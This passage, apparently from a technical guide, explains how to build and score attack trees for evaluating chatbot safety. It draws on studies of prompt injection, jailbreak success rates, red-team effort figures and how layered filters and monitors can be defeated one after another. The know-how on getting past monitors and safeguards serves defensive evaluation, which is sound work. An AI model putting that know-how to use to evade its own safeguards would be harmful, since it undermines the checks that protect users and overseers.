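The company's engineers can test most of the leaves separately. They can send messages straight to the input filter, give sample replies to the output filter, and question the model with both filters switched off. Someone who installs alarms can check whether the model's answers are accurate. These tests will show which leaves are worth combining, but the engineers still need to try the combinations on the whole product.

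### A published tree for a healthcare assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, used their earlier list of threats to build attack trees for a healthcare assistant. Patients and doctors type questions into a web application. A program called the orchestrator plans how to answer them, fetches patient records, consults outside services such as a translator and a medical knowledge base, and sends prompts to a language model. The design adapts openCHA, an open-source health agent.

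Their data flow diagram has five external entities, thirty-three data flows, seven processes and four data stores, divided by eight trust boundaries. They took threats from STRIDE, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10, and sorted them into conventional cyberattacks, attacks on machine-learning models, and "conversational" attacks such as prompt injection. In the earlier study they assumed nobody would retrain the model after installing it, but the later one allows retraining, so an attacker can also tamper with the training data.

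There are three goals, each the root of its own tree: intervening in medical procedures, leaking health records, and disrupting access to the system. For lack of space, the paper presents only the first in detail. It has five main branches:

- **Prompt injection**
- **Session mismanagement**, such as taking over another user's session with a stolen login token
- **Orchestration errors**, such as adding false tasks to the orchestrator's plan
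- **Model tampering**, including replacing the model with a malicious copy
- **Interception**, in which the attacker changes messages between the user and the web application

Prompt injection is the only branch that depends mainly on how the model responds to what someone writes. Even this branch begins with the attacker's access to the prompts, which can come from hijacking an account, infecting a device, stealing a key, intercepting traffic or being a malicious user. The next nodes are direct injection, with explicit or disguised commands, and indirect injection through an outside source. All the disguises, false authorities and invented scenarios that other researchers have catalogued would have to fit into these few nodes.

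A hospital's security team may need this balance, because a stolen login token can harm a patient as much as a malicious prompt can. For someone evaluating safety behaviour, the prompt-injection branch matters most, and the tree is too coarse there. They could use the tree to find the conditions surrounding the conversation, then divide that branch much further.

The tree also omits accidents. In the earlier study, Nagaraja and Bahsi assumed that the model's answers were trustworthy and left out hallucination. The analysis therefore doesn't cover a model that misdiagnoses a stroke with no attacker involved. Van hamme and colleagues do include accidents, such as the assistant writing, on its own, a faulty database command that corrupts customers' bookings.

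### Preconditions and scores

Nagaraja and Bahsi describe each threat by its precondition, its execution and its final impact. For an indirect prompt injection, the precondition is that the system uses an outside source without checking what it supplies. In the execution phase, the attacker hides an instruction in that source. The impact might be that the model recommends a drug the patient should not take.

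This division helps engineers find defences that work against several attacks. Poisoning the knowledge base with false information has the same precondition as the hidden instruction, so checking outside material could help against both. Tampering with the model through its training data has three preconditions, joined by AND: access to the data, a plan to retrain the model, and poor checking of the data. Removing any one of them blocks that attack. An engineer can often check whether a precondition holds by inspecting the system, without attacking it.

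From the tree, Nagaraja and Bahsi derive four risks and give each a score for likelihood and another for impact. Likelihood runs from 1 for "rare" to 5 for "almost certain", and impact from 1, where no patient is harmed, to 5 for life-threatening harm or failure of the whole system. They multiply the two scores to rank the risks:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
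| Corrupted medication recommendations | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Each risk's likelihood is that of its easiest route. For the top two risks, this is prompt injection, which Nagaraja and Bahsi rate 4 because it requires little medical or technical knowledge. That makes it easy to attempt, but how often it succeeds depends on the model and its filters. They did not test these, so two hospitals with very different models could get the same score.

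Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge that if a hospital made prompt injection harder, another route could become the easiest. They rate interception at 3, so even complete protection against prompt injection might lower the misdiagnosis score only from 20 to 15. The owner in Schneier's safe example had the same problem after raising the price of a bribe. Medical and security experts have not yet reviewed the scores, though Nagaraja and Bahsi plan to ask them to.

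### Whether trees help people find threats

The best evidence that attack trees help people find threats comes from comparisons with misuse cases. A misuse case describes an unwanted use of a system, such as "steal a customer's password", and shows who would do it and which normal uses it threatens. Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2025) report in *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* that an experiment by Opdahl and Sindre, published in 2009, found that attack trees allowed better analysis than misuse cases.

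Earlier experiments had used students. *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (Karpati, Redda and colleagues, 2014) repeated the comparison with people who worked in industry, and attack trees again helped participants identify more threats. Misuse cases tended to bring out threats from earlier stages of a system's development, so an analyst who uses only attack trees may miss some of these.

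This is modest support for using attack trees on chatbots. The experiments compared two kinds of diagram, so they do not show how much better a tree is than a plain list or simply trying attacks. Finding more threats is useful only if the additional ones are real. Both studies are older than today's chatbots, and Schiele and Gadyatskaya report that relatively few studies have examined whether people find attack–defence trees usable and useful. An evaluation team could run its own small test by giving half its members a tree and the other half a list, then counting the working attacks each group finds.

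### Trees drafted by language models

Language models can now draft a tree in minutes. *ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon Web Services, describes a program that starts from an application's source code. A language model describes the system, lists threats, draws a tree for each one and proposes defences. Ordinary software checks the structure of each result, for example that every node has a valid parent, and sends faulty results back. These checks cannot detect a correctly formatted attack that makes no sense.

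Before the program draws the trees, a human expert can correct the description of the system, answer questions about it and edit the list of threats. Catching mistakes in the trees themselves requires a later review.

Leo and colleagues tried the program on seven sample applications, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. On average, it produced 12 threats and about 240 steps per application. They compared it with a single request to the same model for the whole analysis:

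| | ThreatForest | Single request |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps | 240 | 87 |
| Quality of threat descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Quality of attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Quality of proposed defences | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |
| Time per application | 9.2 minutes | 6.9 minutes |

On this scale, 0.5 is "acceptable" and 0.75 is "good". The full program gave many more steps and slightly better trees, while the single request gave better threat descriptions and defences for about a sixth of the price. The single request may be enough for a first draft that a person will rewrite anyway.

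Language models also gave the quality scores. Three raters with different instructions scored each item, and a fourth could confirm or lower the result. A model from another company scored a sample of 56 items and gave the same label only about half the time, mostly because it was more generous. Its labels were nearly always within one level of the originals. None of these raters tried the attacks. Leo and colleagues also warn that a model judging another model's work may overlook the same things.

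One of the seven applications was a chatbot, and its trees scored 0.59. In the example Leo and colleagues give from it, an employee copies private information from the database of past conversations. This is a real threat, but it doesn't involve talking to the chatbot. Source code can show which filters an application uses and who can read its logs, but it normally doesn't show what the model has learned to refuse. A program that works from source code therefore has little information about the branch where the model complies.

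An evaluator also needs to check how such a program uses AND nodes. Leo and colleagues treat each path from the root to a leaf as a complete attack scenario, which is correct only if every node on the path is an OR node. None of the nine root-to-leaf paths in the hardware shop's tree is a complete attack.

*SynAT* (2026) describes a program that builds attack trees from online security discussions. Huawei accepted 84% of the program's trees for the company's knowledge base, which grew by 42%. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than a score from another model. But such a program can only collect attacks that people have already discussed, so it is more useful for keeping a tree up to date than for finding new ones.

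*Cybersecurity AI* (2026) compares language models with human experts at drawing attack graphs, diagrams of how an attack proceeds step by step. In one security exercise, the human's graph had nine nodes, while those from five models had four to eight. All five models identified the exercise's one vulnerability, but GPT-4o left out important parts of the procedure. The evaluators noted that an attack graph need not show every step, so a graph with fewer nodes is not necessarily worse.

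*ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) reports that there is no agreed benchmark for judging threat models, so it is difficult to say which of these programs is best. An evaluator can still ask a language model to act as the second person and suggest additions to a tree, preferably a different model from the one inside the chatbot. Each suggestion then needs the same test as any other leaf.

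## Values on the leaves: success rates, effort and severity scores

After each test of a leaf, the hardware shop's engineers must give it a value. Schneier began with "possible" and "impossible", which suit a safe because a given thief either can or cannot pick a given lock. A chatbot may refuse a request ninety-nine times and answer it the hundredth, so its evaluator usually needs a number as well.

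### What to record

Four kinds of value are useful on a chatbot tree:

| Value | What it describes | What to write beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible or impossible | Whether a stated attacker can do the step at all | The reason for any "impossible" |
| Success rate per attempt | How often a single try works | The requests, the number of attempts and the judge |
| Effort to first success | The hours or dollars someone spent before an attack worked | Who searched, with what tools, and what counted as success |
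| Skill required | The least able attacker who can do the step | Whether the skill is for inventing the attack or only for using it |

Every value also needs a date, the model version and a list of the safeguard layers that were active.

The choice of requests can reverse a comparison between models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the rates at which three of the company's models followed its cybersecurity policy on two sets of difficult cases. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of the three on cases from real conversations (92.8%) and the highest on synthetic cases (97.5%). Neither figure can be converted into an attack success rate, because both sets include legitimate requests that the model should answer.

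The list of layers matters because developers change the layers between a test and a release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took six hours to develop an attack on GPT-5.5 that got prohibited answers to every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the safeguards as they were before those updates.

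### Repeated attempts

Suppose a route works in 1% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the success rate per attempt and n is the number of attempts. With p = 0.01, the chance is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. A leaf with a value of 1% is close to a certainty for an attacker who has an evening to spare and a program that resends messages.

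Published rates often cover several attempts. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), an article about the International AI Safety Report, puts the success rate of prompt injection at about 50% when the attacker gets ten attempts. If each attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate per attempt would be about 6.7%. An evaluator could correctly write either figure on the leaf, depending on whether the value covers ten attempts or one.

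Independence is a strong assumption, and repeated attempts may succeed less or more often than it predicts. A 1% average over a hundred requests might mean that one request always works and the other ninety-nine never do. An attacker who wants one of the ninety-nine then gains nothing by trying 300 times. Resending an identical message to a deterministic filter doesn't help either. But attackers learn from refusals, so their fiftieth attempt may be much better than their first. The evaluator can detect differences between requests by repeating each one many times and counting its successes separately.

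Account review also changes the calculation. If the provider closes an account after 20 suspicious messages, an attacker whose method works 1% of the time has about an 18% chance of success per account, and needs 15 accounts to make 300 attempts. A tree with only success rates on its leaves would omit this effect.

### What a clean test can rule out

Now suppose the engineers try a leaf 300 times and it never works. They might want to mark it impossible, but a route with a true success rate of 1% would produce 300 failures in a row about 5% of the time. The highest rate that a clean test cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, is the p for which

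(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which is almost exactly 1%. A convenient approximation for any clean test is 3 divided by the number of attempts, so it takes about 3,000 failures to bring the bound down to 0.1%.

This is the earlier calculation in reverse. After 300 attempts without a success, the engineers still can't rule out a success rate that would give an attacker a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. An attacker who tries only ten times would have at most about a 10% chance. To give assurance, a tester has to make many more attempts than the attacker will.

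A small test in which every attempt fails is even weaker evidence. Nguyen and colleagues tried 50 requests once each on Llama 2 and all failed, but half of the same requests worked at least once when tried 100 times. If all the requests had been equally likely to succeed, the second result would imply a success rate of about 0.7% per attempt. At that rate, 50 single tries would all fail 71% of the time.

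The bound also covers only the kind of attempt that the testers made. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, built software to combine more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques. As it reports in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological or cyber threats, and it found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

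For those two models, the 1,000 failed random attacks suggest that at most about 0.3% of attacks assembled this way would be universal jailbreaks. This estimate doesn't cover attacks made from other ingredients. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

Even a well-founded rating of "impossible" can be wrong when an attacker combines steps. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The testers at first thought other protections in the product made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the model through its input, and the whole chain worked about half the time.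 An evaluator who had marked the flaws impossible and deleted them from the tree would have missed this attack.

Marking a leaf "impossible" is safest where the product lacks something the attack needs. The hardware shop's chatbot accepts no files, so nobody can hide instructions in one. For other leaves, "0 of 300" is a better mark, because a later reader can calculate which success rates it rules out. The evaluator can then make further attempts on the leaves where they would matter most. UK AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

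### Expert hours and dollars

A success rate can be measured only for an attack that already exists. For a well-defended chatbot, finding one may be most of the work, so evaluators also measure how long the search takes.

The best-known figures come from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which compares tests of two systems released six months apart. In both tests, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. The first search took 10 minutes because the expert could use a publicly known weakness. The second required a new attack and took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so a leaf value of "possible" or "impossible" would not have distinguished these two systems.

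Each of these figures comes from one search, and searches depend partly on luck. If success comes at random, with the same chance in every hour, a single search that ends after 7 hours is compatible with an average from about 2 hours to more than 270. The difference between the two systems is harder to explain by luck. If they were equally hard, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first in only about one in 43 comparisons. But AISI picked this pair to illustrate progress, so the typical improvement is probably smaller.

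The hours also apply only to the harm that was tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. It also describes open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, as 15 times easier to break than closed ones. UK AISI explains that some monitors cover only one category of harm, and that a category with few innocent uses is easier to block. A monitor for biological weapons doesn't block instructions for disabling a burglar alarm, so the hardware shop can't use the 7 hours in its own tree.

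The time an expert takes to develop an attack is a poor estimate of how long anyone else would take. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. But once an expert has published one, a novice only has to copy it, and the value on the leaf can suddenly drop from hours to minutes. The evaluator should therefore record separately the effort needed to invent an attack and the effort needed to use it.

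Software can also do some of the searching. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes an AISI team that asked a chatbot to list ingredients for a biological weapon. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send thousands of prompts until it answered. In February 2026, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a tool can replace a day of expert work with computing time, so a leaf's value in expert hours may become too high even if the chatbot stays the same.

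A dollar cost can include both kinds of work. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two models with no failures, it puts the cost above $14,200, a lower bound from a search that found nothing. This figure has the same weakness as a "0 of 300" mark. It would rise if FAR.AI kept searching without success, and could fall to almost nothing if someone published an attack.

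The same test suggests how much skill helps an attacker. Combining techniques at random produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, out of 1,000 attacks each. Expert guidance produced 385 and 231, out of 500 each. If each attack counts once, the success rate for Grok rises from about 6% to 77% when an expert chooses the combination. A single rate for "combine known techniques" would hide that difference, so the leaf needs a separate value for each attacker profile.

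FAR.AI also points out that an attacker refused by one model can try another. The hardware shop's root concerns what a customer gets from the shop's own chatbot, so other companies' models don't belong on the tree. If the root were "someone learns how to disable an alarm", every available chatbot would be a branch under an OR node, and the root's effort score would be that of the easiest chatbot to defeat.

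### Three layers and one message

Success rates are most misleading at AND nodes. Suppose an input filter, the model and an output filter each fail on 10% of harmful requests. Multiplying the rates gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one request in a thousand, which is right only if the layers fail independently. The actual rate could be as high as 10%, a hundred times higher, if they all fail on the same requests, or zero if no request defeats all three.

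The general rule is to multiply the first layer's failure rate by the second's on requests that got past the first, and then by the third's on requests that got past both. Suppose the input filter misses 10% of harmful requests, the model answers half of those because it and the filter had similar training examples, and the output filter misses 40% of the resulting replies. All three layers then fail on 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 2%, of harmful requests. Each layer might still fail on only 10% of all harmful requests when tested separately, so those tests would not show that the true rate is twenty times the 0.1% estimated by assuming independence.

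Separate tests can also use a different message for each layer, but a real user's message usually has to defeat all three at once. The only reliable value for the AND node is therefore the success rate of attacks on the whole product.

Even that value depends on how the attacker searches. Help Net Security reports tests in which layered protections collapsed when attackers wrote prompts that targeted each filter in sequence. If three independent layers each fail one time in ten, an attacker who needs all three to fail in the same random attempt will make 1,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can defeat them one after another, keeping what worked, needs about 10 attempts per layer, or 30 in all. This second attacker has to know which layer blocked each attempt, so a product that gives the same refusal whichever layer intervened makes the search harder.

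In GPT-5.5, the layers failed on different inputs. In tests of biological misuse, persistent experts could get the model itself to fail, but a separate classifier identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks. OpenAI says its final safeguards blocked all the serious biological jailbreaks that these tests had identified and verified. This is good evidence that the classifier catches attacks that the model's own refusals miss. It is weaker evidence about new attacks, since OpenAI already knew about the ones it checked.

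Adding a component to a monitor can also give attackers another way past it, as OpenAI's cybersecurity monitor shows. A fast classifier first decides whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity. To save computing power, only the conversations it flags go to a second, slower model, which judges whether the reply is dangerous. An attacker can get past the monitor by fooling either component, so the two belong under an OR node. If each independently misses 10% of dangerous cases, the monitor misses 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. An evaluator who multiplied the two failure rates would wrongly get 1%.

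Dependence between layers can change with the model. Like Wei and colleagues, UK AISI warns that a capable chatbot may understand a language or code that a weaker monitor does not, so the monitor fails on the messages that the chatbot can answer. Across the models in a public attack competition, AISI found almost no relation between general ability and resistance to attack, with ability accounting for about 10% of the variation.

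### Scores borrowed from software flaws

An evaluator without test results might look for ready-made numbers. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, return to their healthcare assistant and take values from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. For each leaf, they find a similar flaw in a public catalogue and copy the part of its score that describes how easy it is to exploit:

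E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors are how near the attacker has to be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges the attacker needs (PR), and whether another person has to do something (UI). Each factor takes one of a few fixed weights. An attack over the internet with low complexity, no privileges and no action by another person scores 3.89, the maximum. If only the complexity rises to high, the score falls to 2.22.

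An OR node takes the highest score among its children, because the attacker will choose the easiest option. An AND node takes the lowest, because the hardest step limits the attacker. The analyst scores impact only once, at the root. This lets the analyst reuse a branch such as "hijack a user's session" in several trees, and avoids counting the same harm at every step.

Nagaraja and Bahsi add a rule for steps in sequence. The execution step takes its complexity from the majority of the alternative preconditions, and a tie counts as high. They illustrate this with two preconditions:

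1. The first scores 2.8 with low complexity, and the second 1.6 with high complexity. The higher score is 2.8.
2. The execution step takes the label "high", and they assume that it then scores 2.1.
3. The path scores the lower of 2.8 and 2.1, which is 2.1.
4. The impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. Adding 2.1 and rounding up to one decimal place gives a base score of 5.7.

They call the majority in this example "tie-free", but it is a tie, with one low label and one high. The result stands because their rule resolves ties as high. They call this default conservative, although high complexity makes the attack look harder and the system safer. With the label "low", the execution step would score about 3.7, the path 2.8 and the whole attack 6.4.

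A larger problem with the majority rule is that an analyst could make a system look safer by adding difficult routes to the tree. If the tree had only the first precondition, the label would be low and the score 6.4. Adding a second, harder route lowers the score to 5.7, even though an extra option can't leave an attacker worse off.

The scores barely differ across the full trees. Thirteen of the fifteen main branches score 7.5, including prompt injection, tampering with the model and exhausting its computing resources. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that they assumed no defences at this stage, and that most of the attacks work over a network with little difficulty and no privileges. They recommend using the scores to compare defences and warn against treating equal scores as equal risks.

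For that comparison, they recalculate the branches for prompt injection and orchestration errors in the tree for interference with medical procedures. They rate the cost of each defence from 1 to 4:

| Defence package | Prompt injection: score | Cost levels | Orchestration errors: score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | – | 7.5 | – |
| Main preconditions only | 6.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 2–4 |
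| All preconditions | 5.3 | 2–3 | 5.3 | 3–4 |
| Execution step only | 5.9 | 1–3 | 5.3 | 2–4 |
| Both sides | 5.3 | 2–4 | 5.3 | 3–4 |

Protecting one precondition against prompt injection helps only a little, because the attacker moves to the next easiest precondition. Protecting all of them works better than filtering prompts. For orchestration errors, protecting the execution step alone works as well as protecting everything. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as a way to avoid spending twice on the same reduction. The cost levels are less helpful because they give the range among the defences in a package, not their total, so five defences at levels 2 and 3 can look cheaper than one at level 3.

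The last row also shows a limit of taking the minimum. For prompt injection, the full package includes human approval of high-impact actions, yet the score stays at 5.3. Under the minimum, a second obstacle changes the score only if it is harder than the first. For success rates, the minimum would correspond to layers that all fail on the same inputs, which is a sensible worst case but can't show what an independent layer adds. Nagaraja and Bahsi say that human approval makes the system safer in operation. They also leave logging and alerts out of the score because these don't make an individual attack harder, so account review would not affect the score either.

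For a public chatbot, the results would be misleading. Suppose anyone can use the healthcare assistant, so that a malicious user needs no privileges and scores 3.89. The hospital then applies the rest of the "all preconditions" package, which protects accounts, devices, keys and connections. Three of the five preconditions now have high complexity, so the execution step also becomes "high". The attack's score falls from 7.5 to 5.9, even though the malicious user can still type the same prompts with the same chance of success.

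A more basic difficulty with borrowing scores from software flaws is that none of the four factors is a success rate. A catalogue entry describes a particular fault in a particular program, and the factors describe the conditions for exploiting it. A chatbot that complies with one malicious prompt in a hundred could therefore get the same score as one that complies with half of them. Complexity has only two levels, so a filter that stops a third of attacks and one that stops nearly all of them would both change "low" to "high". Nagaraja and Bahsi assume, without testing, that their defences produce such changes.

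The paper acknowledges some of this, citing earlier work by Bahar and Wazan, who found that CVSS version 3.1 scores vary too little between individual attacks on language models. Scoring whole paths was meant to separate them better, but it mostly did not, since thirteen of fifteen branches got the same score. The paper also notes that the standard cannot represent some failures peculiar to these systems, such as tools that call each other in an endless loop, and suggests moving to version 4.0, which makes finer distinctions.

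The borrowed scores make most sense on the conventional parts of a tree, such as stealing a login token or intercepting a connection, where the catalogue contains real faults of the same kind. On the branch where the model complies, a few hundred test messages would provide more information than a borrowed score. The evaluator should keep scores and success rates in separate columns, because taking the minimum of an exploitability of 3.89 and a success rate of 1% is meaningless.

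## Checking the tree against red-team findings

The values on the leaves describe only the attacks in the tree. An evaluator can set every value carefully and still miss the route an attacker takes, so the evaluator also has to find out how many real attacks are missing from the tree.

### The formal standard

*Is my attack tree correct?* (Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy, 2017) gives an exact test for analysts who have a complete model of their system. In its example, an attacker starts outside a building and wants to reach the back room, which holds a safe, without the camera detecting them. The model has a variable for everything that matters, such as where the attacker is, which keys they hold, which doors are locked and whether the camera is on. A state is one combination of values for all the variables. A transition is a step from one state to the next, such as unlocking a door, and an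 attack is a path through the states.

Each node's goal consists of a starting condition and an end condition. At the root, the attacker starts outside with no keys and ends in the back room, undetected. Every path from the first condition to the second achieves the goal. The node's children, combined by AND, OR or SAND, also describe a set of paths, and the analyst compares the two sets:

- **Meet:** at least one path achieves the node's goal and fits its children.
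- **Under-Match:** every path that fits the children achieves the goal.
- **Over-Match:** every path that achieves the goal fits the children.
- **Match:** the two sets are identical.

Suppose the tree has one branch for the back room's window and one for the doors, but the analyst forgot a window in the roof. The root still has Under-Match, because both branches lead to the back room. It doesn't have Over-Match, because an attacker can climb in through the roof and achieve the root's goal without following either branch.

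Audinot and colleagues recommend Over-Match for planning defences, since nobody will design a countermeasure for a path the tree omits. Under-Match is enough for finding a weakness. They expect few handmade trees to achieve Match, because experts usually work from example scenarios, which give only Meet. Checking can be slow even with a complete model. Software can check OR and SAND nodes quickly, but some checks at AND nodes are NP-complete, and a chatbot's safeguard layers belong under an AND node.

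The larger obstacle, as with any test for completeness, is that nobody has such a model of a chatbot. A chatbot's state includes the whole conversation so far, and a single 100-word message drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible forms. Audinot and colleagues assume that the modeller can shrink a large system by treating similar states as one. For a chatbot, the modeller would have to know in advance which messages the chatbot handles alike, which is what the evaluation is meant to discover. The end condition is also hard to specify, because only a judge can decide whether a reply contains usable instructions.

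Evaluators can use red-team findings as a weaker but practical test of completeness. Each finding is one observed path to the root. If a finding fits no branch, the tree is missing a branch, and the evaluator knows what it is. Findings that fit don't prove that the tree is complete, but the share of findings that fit is evidence of how much the tree covers.

### Placing the findings

The check has six steps:

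1. Freeze the tree by saving a dated copy, together with written rules for what belongs in each leaf.
2. Collect findings that nobody used to build the tree, and remove exact copies.
3. Have two people place each finding separately, without seeing each other's choices.
4. Record how often they agree, then settle the disagreements and count the placements.
5. Revise the tree.
6. Repeat the check with findings collected after the revision.

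On the hardware shop's tree, a successful attack needs both a way to make the model comply and a way past each filter. The two people should place findings under one of these branches at a time, because otherwise every finding would seem to belong in several places.

Suppose the shop's evaluator has divided "the model complies" into specific techniques and added an "other" leaf to each group of them. The evaluator then collects 200 findings, with this result:

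| Where the finding goes | Findings | Share | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specific leaf | 164 | 82% | Check that no leaf is so broad that it takes in unrelated attacks |
| An "other" leaf | 18 | 9% | Look for techniques that recur and give them their own leaves |
| Two leaves | 12 | 6% | Clarify the definitions, or add an AND node if the attack needs both techniques |
| Nowhere | 6 | 3% | Add a branch, or check whether the finding belongs to another root |

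The tree already had one specific technique for 82% of the 200 findings, and this is the informative measure of its coverage. If the findings are a random sample of what attackers do, the true share is probably between 76% and 87%. The evaluator could instead report 97% coverage, because 194 findings have a place on the tree, but that figure includes the "other" leaves, and anyone can raise it to 100% by adding more of them. An "other" leaf doesn't identify anything for a tester to try or a developer to fix.

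A figure of 88% is defensible. It adds the 12 findings that fit two leaves, because the evaluator had thought of both techniques. The evaluator can avoid the dispute by publishing all four counts.

Once the evaluator has added leaves for the findings that didn't fit, the tree will cover close to 100% of the same 200 findings. This figure doesn't test the tree, because the evaluator changed the tree to fit those findings. The evaluator can only check whether the revised tree is better by using later findings.

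Red-teamers, like the second person who helps to build the tree, should work without seeing it. Otherwise they will probably try the attacks at its leaves, and their findings will fit the tree well for that reason alone.

### Leaves that held and leaves nobody tried

A red-team finding records a successful attack, so a leaf without findings may describe an attack that failed a thousand times or one that nobody tried. The evaluator needs separate marks for "worked", "held in *n* attempts" and "not tried". The number of attempts matters because, as with the "0 of 300" mark, it determines which success rates the test can rule out.

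Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, distinguishes attacks that failed from attacks that weren't run. At the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, he tested three of Anthropic's models with automated attacks, using 7,826 harmful requests. One family of attacks used fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it up, and succeeded in 17 of 46,956 attempts against Fable 5. Franco didn't run these attacks against the later Fable 5.1, so he reports that result as "not run" rather than zero.

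Franco also marks tests that stopped early. A software fault halted a program that rewrites a prompt after each refusal, so it covered only 27 of the 55 subcategories of harm for Fable 5. The categories it never reached, including child safety, are blank in his results. One-shot persuasion, by contrast, has a zero for privacy and for cybersecurity, because he ran those attacks and confirmed no successes.

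Marks can also become outdated when the model changes. Persuasion worked in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1, so an evaluator who reused the old mark for Fable 5.1 would have badly underestimated this leaf. Franco used a different attacking model in the second round, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but he considers its direction reliable.

A leaf can also hold for a reason that has nothing to do with the attack. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, built four simple stand-ins for a chatbot to find out which defence stops which attack. One had no defences. Another had only a filter that refuses messages containing well-known jailbreak phrases. The next had only usage limits: a cap on reply length, a list of permitted models and a maximum of five requests per second. The last had all of these, a login for its tools, and a program that removes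 passwords and personal data from text. He sent the same 17 probes to each and counted the signs of failure in the replies:

| Type of failure | No defences | Phrase filter only | Usage limits only | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosed | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tools open to anyone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt revealed | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
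| Unlimited use | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The usage limits removed all twelve jailbreak failures, even though they do not examine what a message says. The testing software had sent its probes in quick succession from one address, and the rate limit rejected everything after the first five requests in a second, including jailbreaks that would otherwise have worked. When Maiorano sent messages slowly in a later test, the same limits blocked none of them. A mark of "held" would therefore be wrong for any attacker who waits a moment between messages. If the company later raised the limit for paying customers, the jailbreaks would unexpectedly start working again.

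Maiorano noticed the problem because he had frozen the probes and his predictions before the first run. He had predicted that jailbreaks would get past the usage limits. Without that record, he might have taken the zero as a sign that the defence had worked.

The phrase filter's zero also overstates how well it protects the system. The filter stopped all six jailbreak probes in the frozen set, but those probes used much the same famous phrases that the filter looks for, so they were an easy test. In a larger set, it blocked only 4 of 20 jailbreak prompts. A language model then reworded those 20 prompts to avoid their telltale words, and the filter blocked 5 of the 100 new versions. Next to "held", a tree should therefore list the layer that stopped the attack and the range of wordings the testers tried.

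These are small tests of artificial targets, and the exact percentages matter less than the mechanism. Maiorano also placed a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the full set of defences and found that the model's own training blocked nothing beyond what the phrase filter blocked. That result is doubtful because his test recognised a refusal only by an error code or one fixed phrase, so it would have missed a refusal that Gemini worded differently. He does not conclude that safety training is weak in general.

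### What the records need to contain

Many red-team datasets don't record enough for someone else to place their findings on a tree. Franco's study shows which details make a difference.

The full conversation is the most important part of the record. In Franco's study, the strongest attack was an automated search through a tree of prompts, which produced 667 confirmed successes against Opus 4.8. The label "tree search" describes only how a program found the prompts, so someone has to read them to place the successes, which could belong in many different leaves. The record also needs the full replies. When Franco read a sample of confirmed successes, about a fifth began with a refusal or a caution and then supplied what the attacker wanted. A record that keeps only the first line of each reply would miscount these as failed attacks.

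The record also needs each judge's verdict. Franco used five judges from different companies and counted a success only if at least four agreed. Under this rule, on the attacks that all three models faced, Fable 5.1 failed in 8.19% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 5.76%. If one judge's vote is enough, the order reverses, with Opus 4.8 at 10.39% and Fable 5.1 at 9.91%. Franco kept the separate votes, so an evaluator whose root has a different threshold can recount them without running the attacks again.

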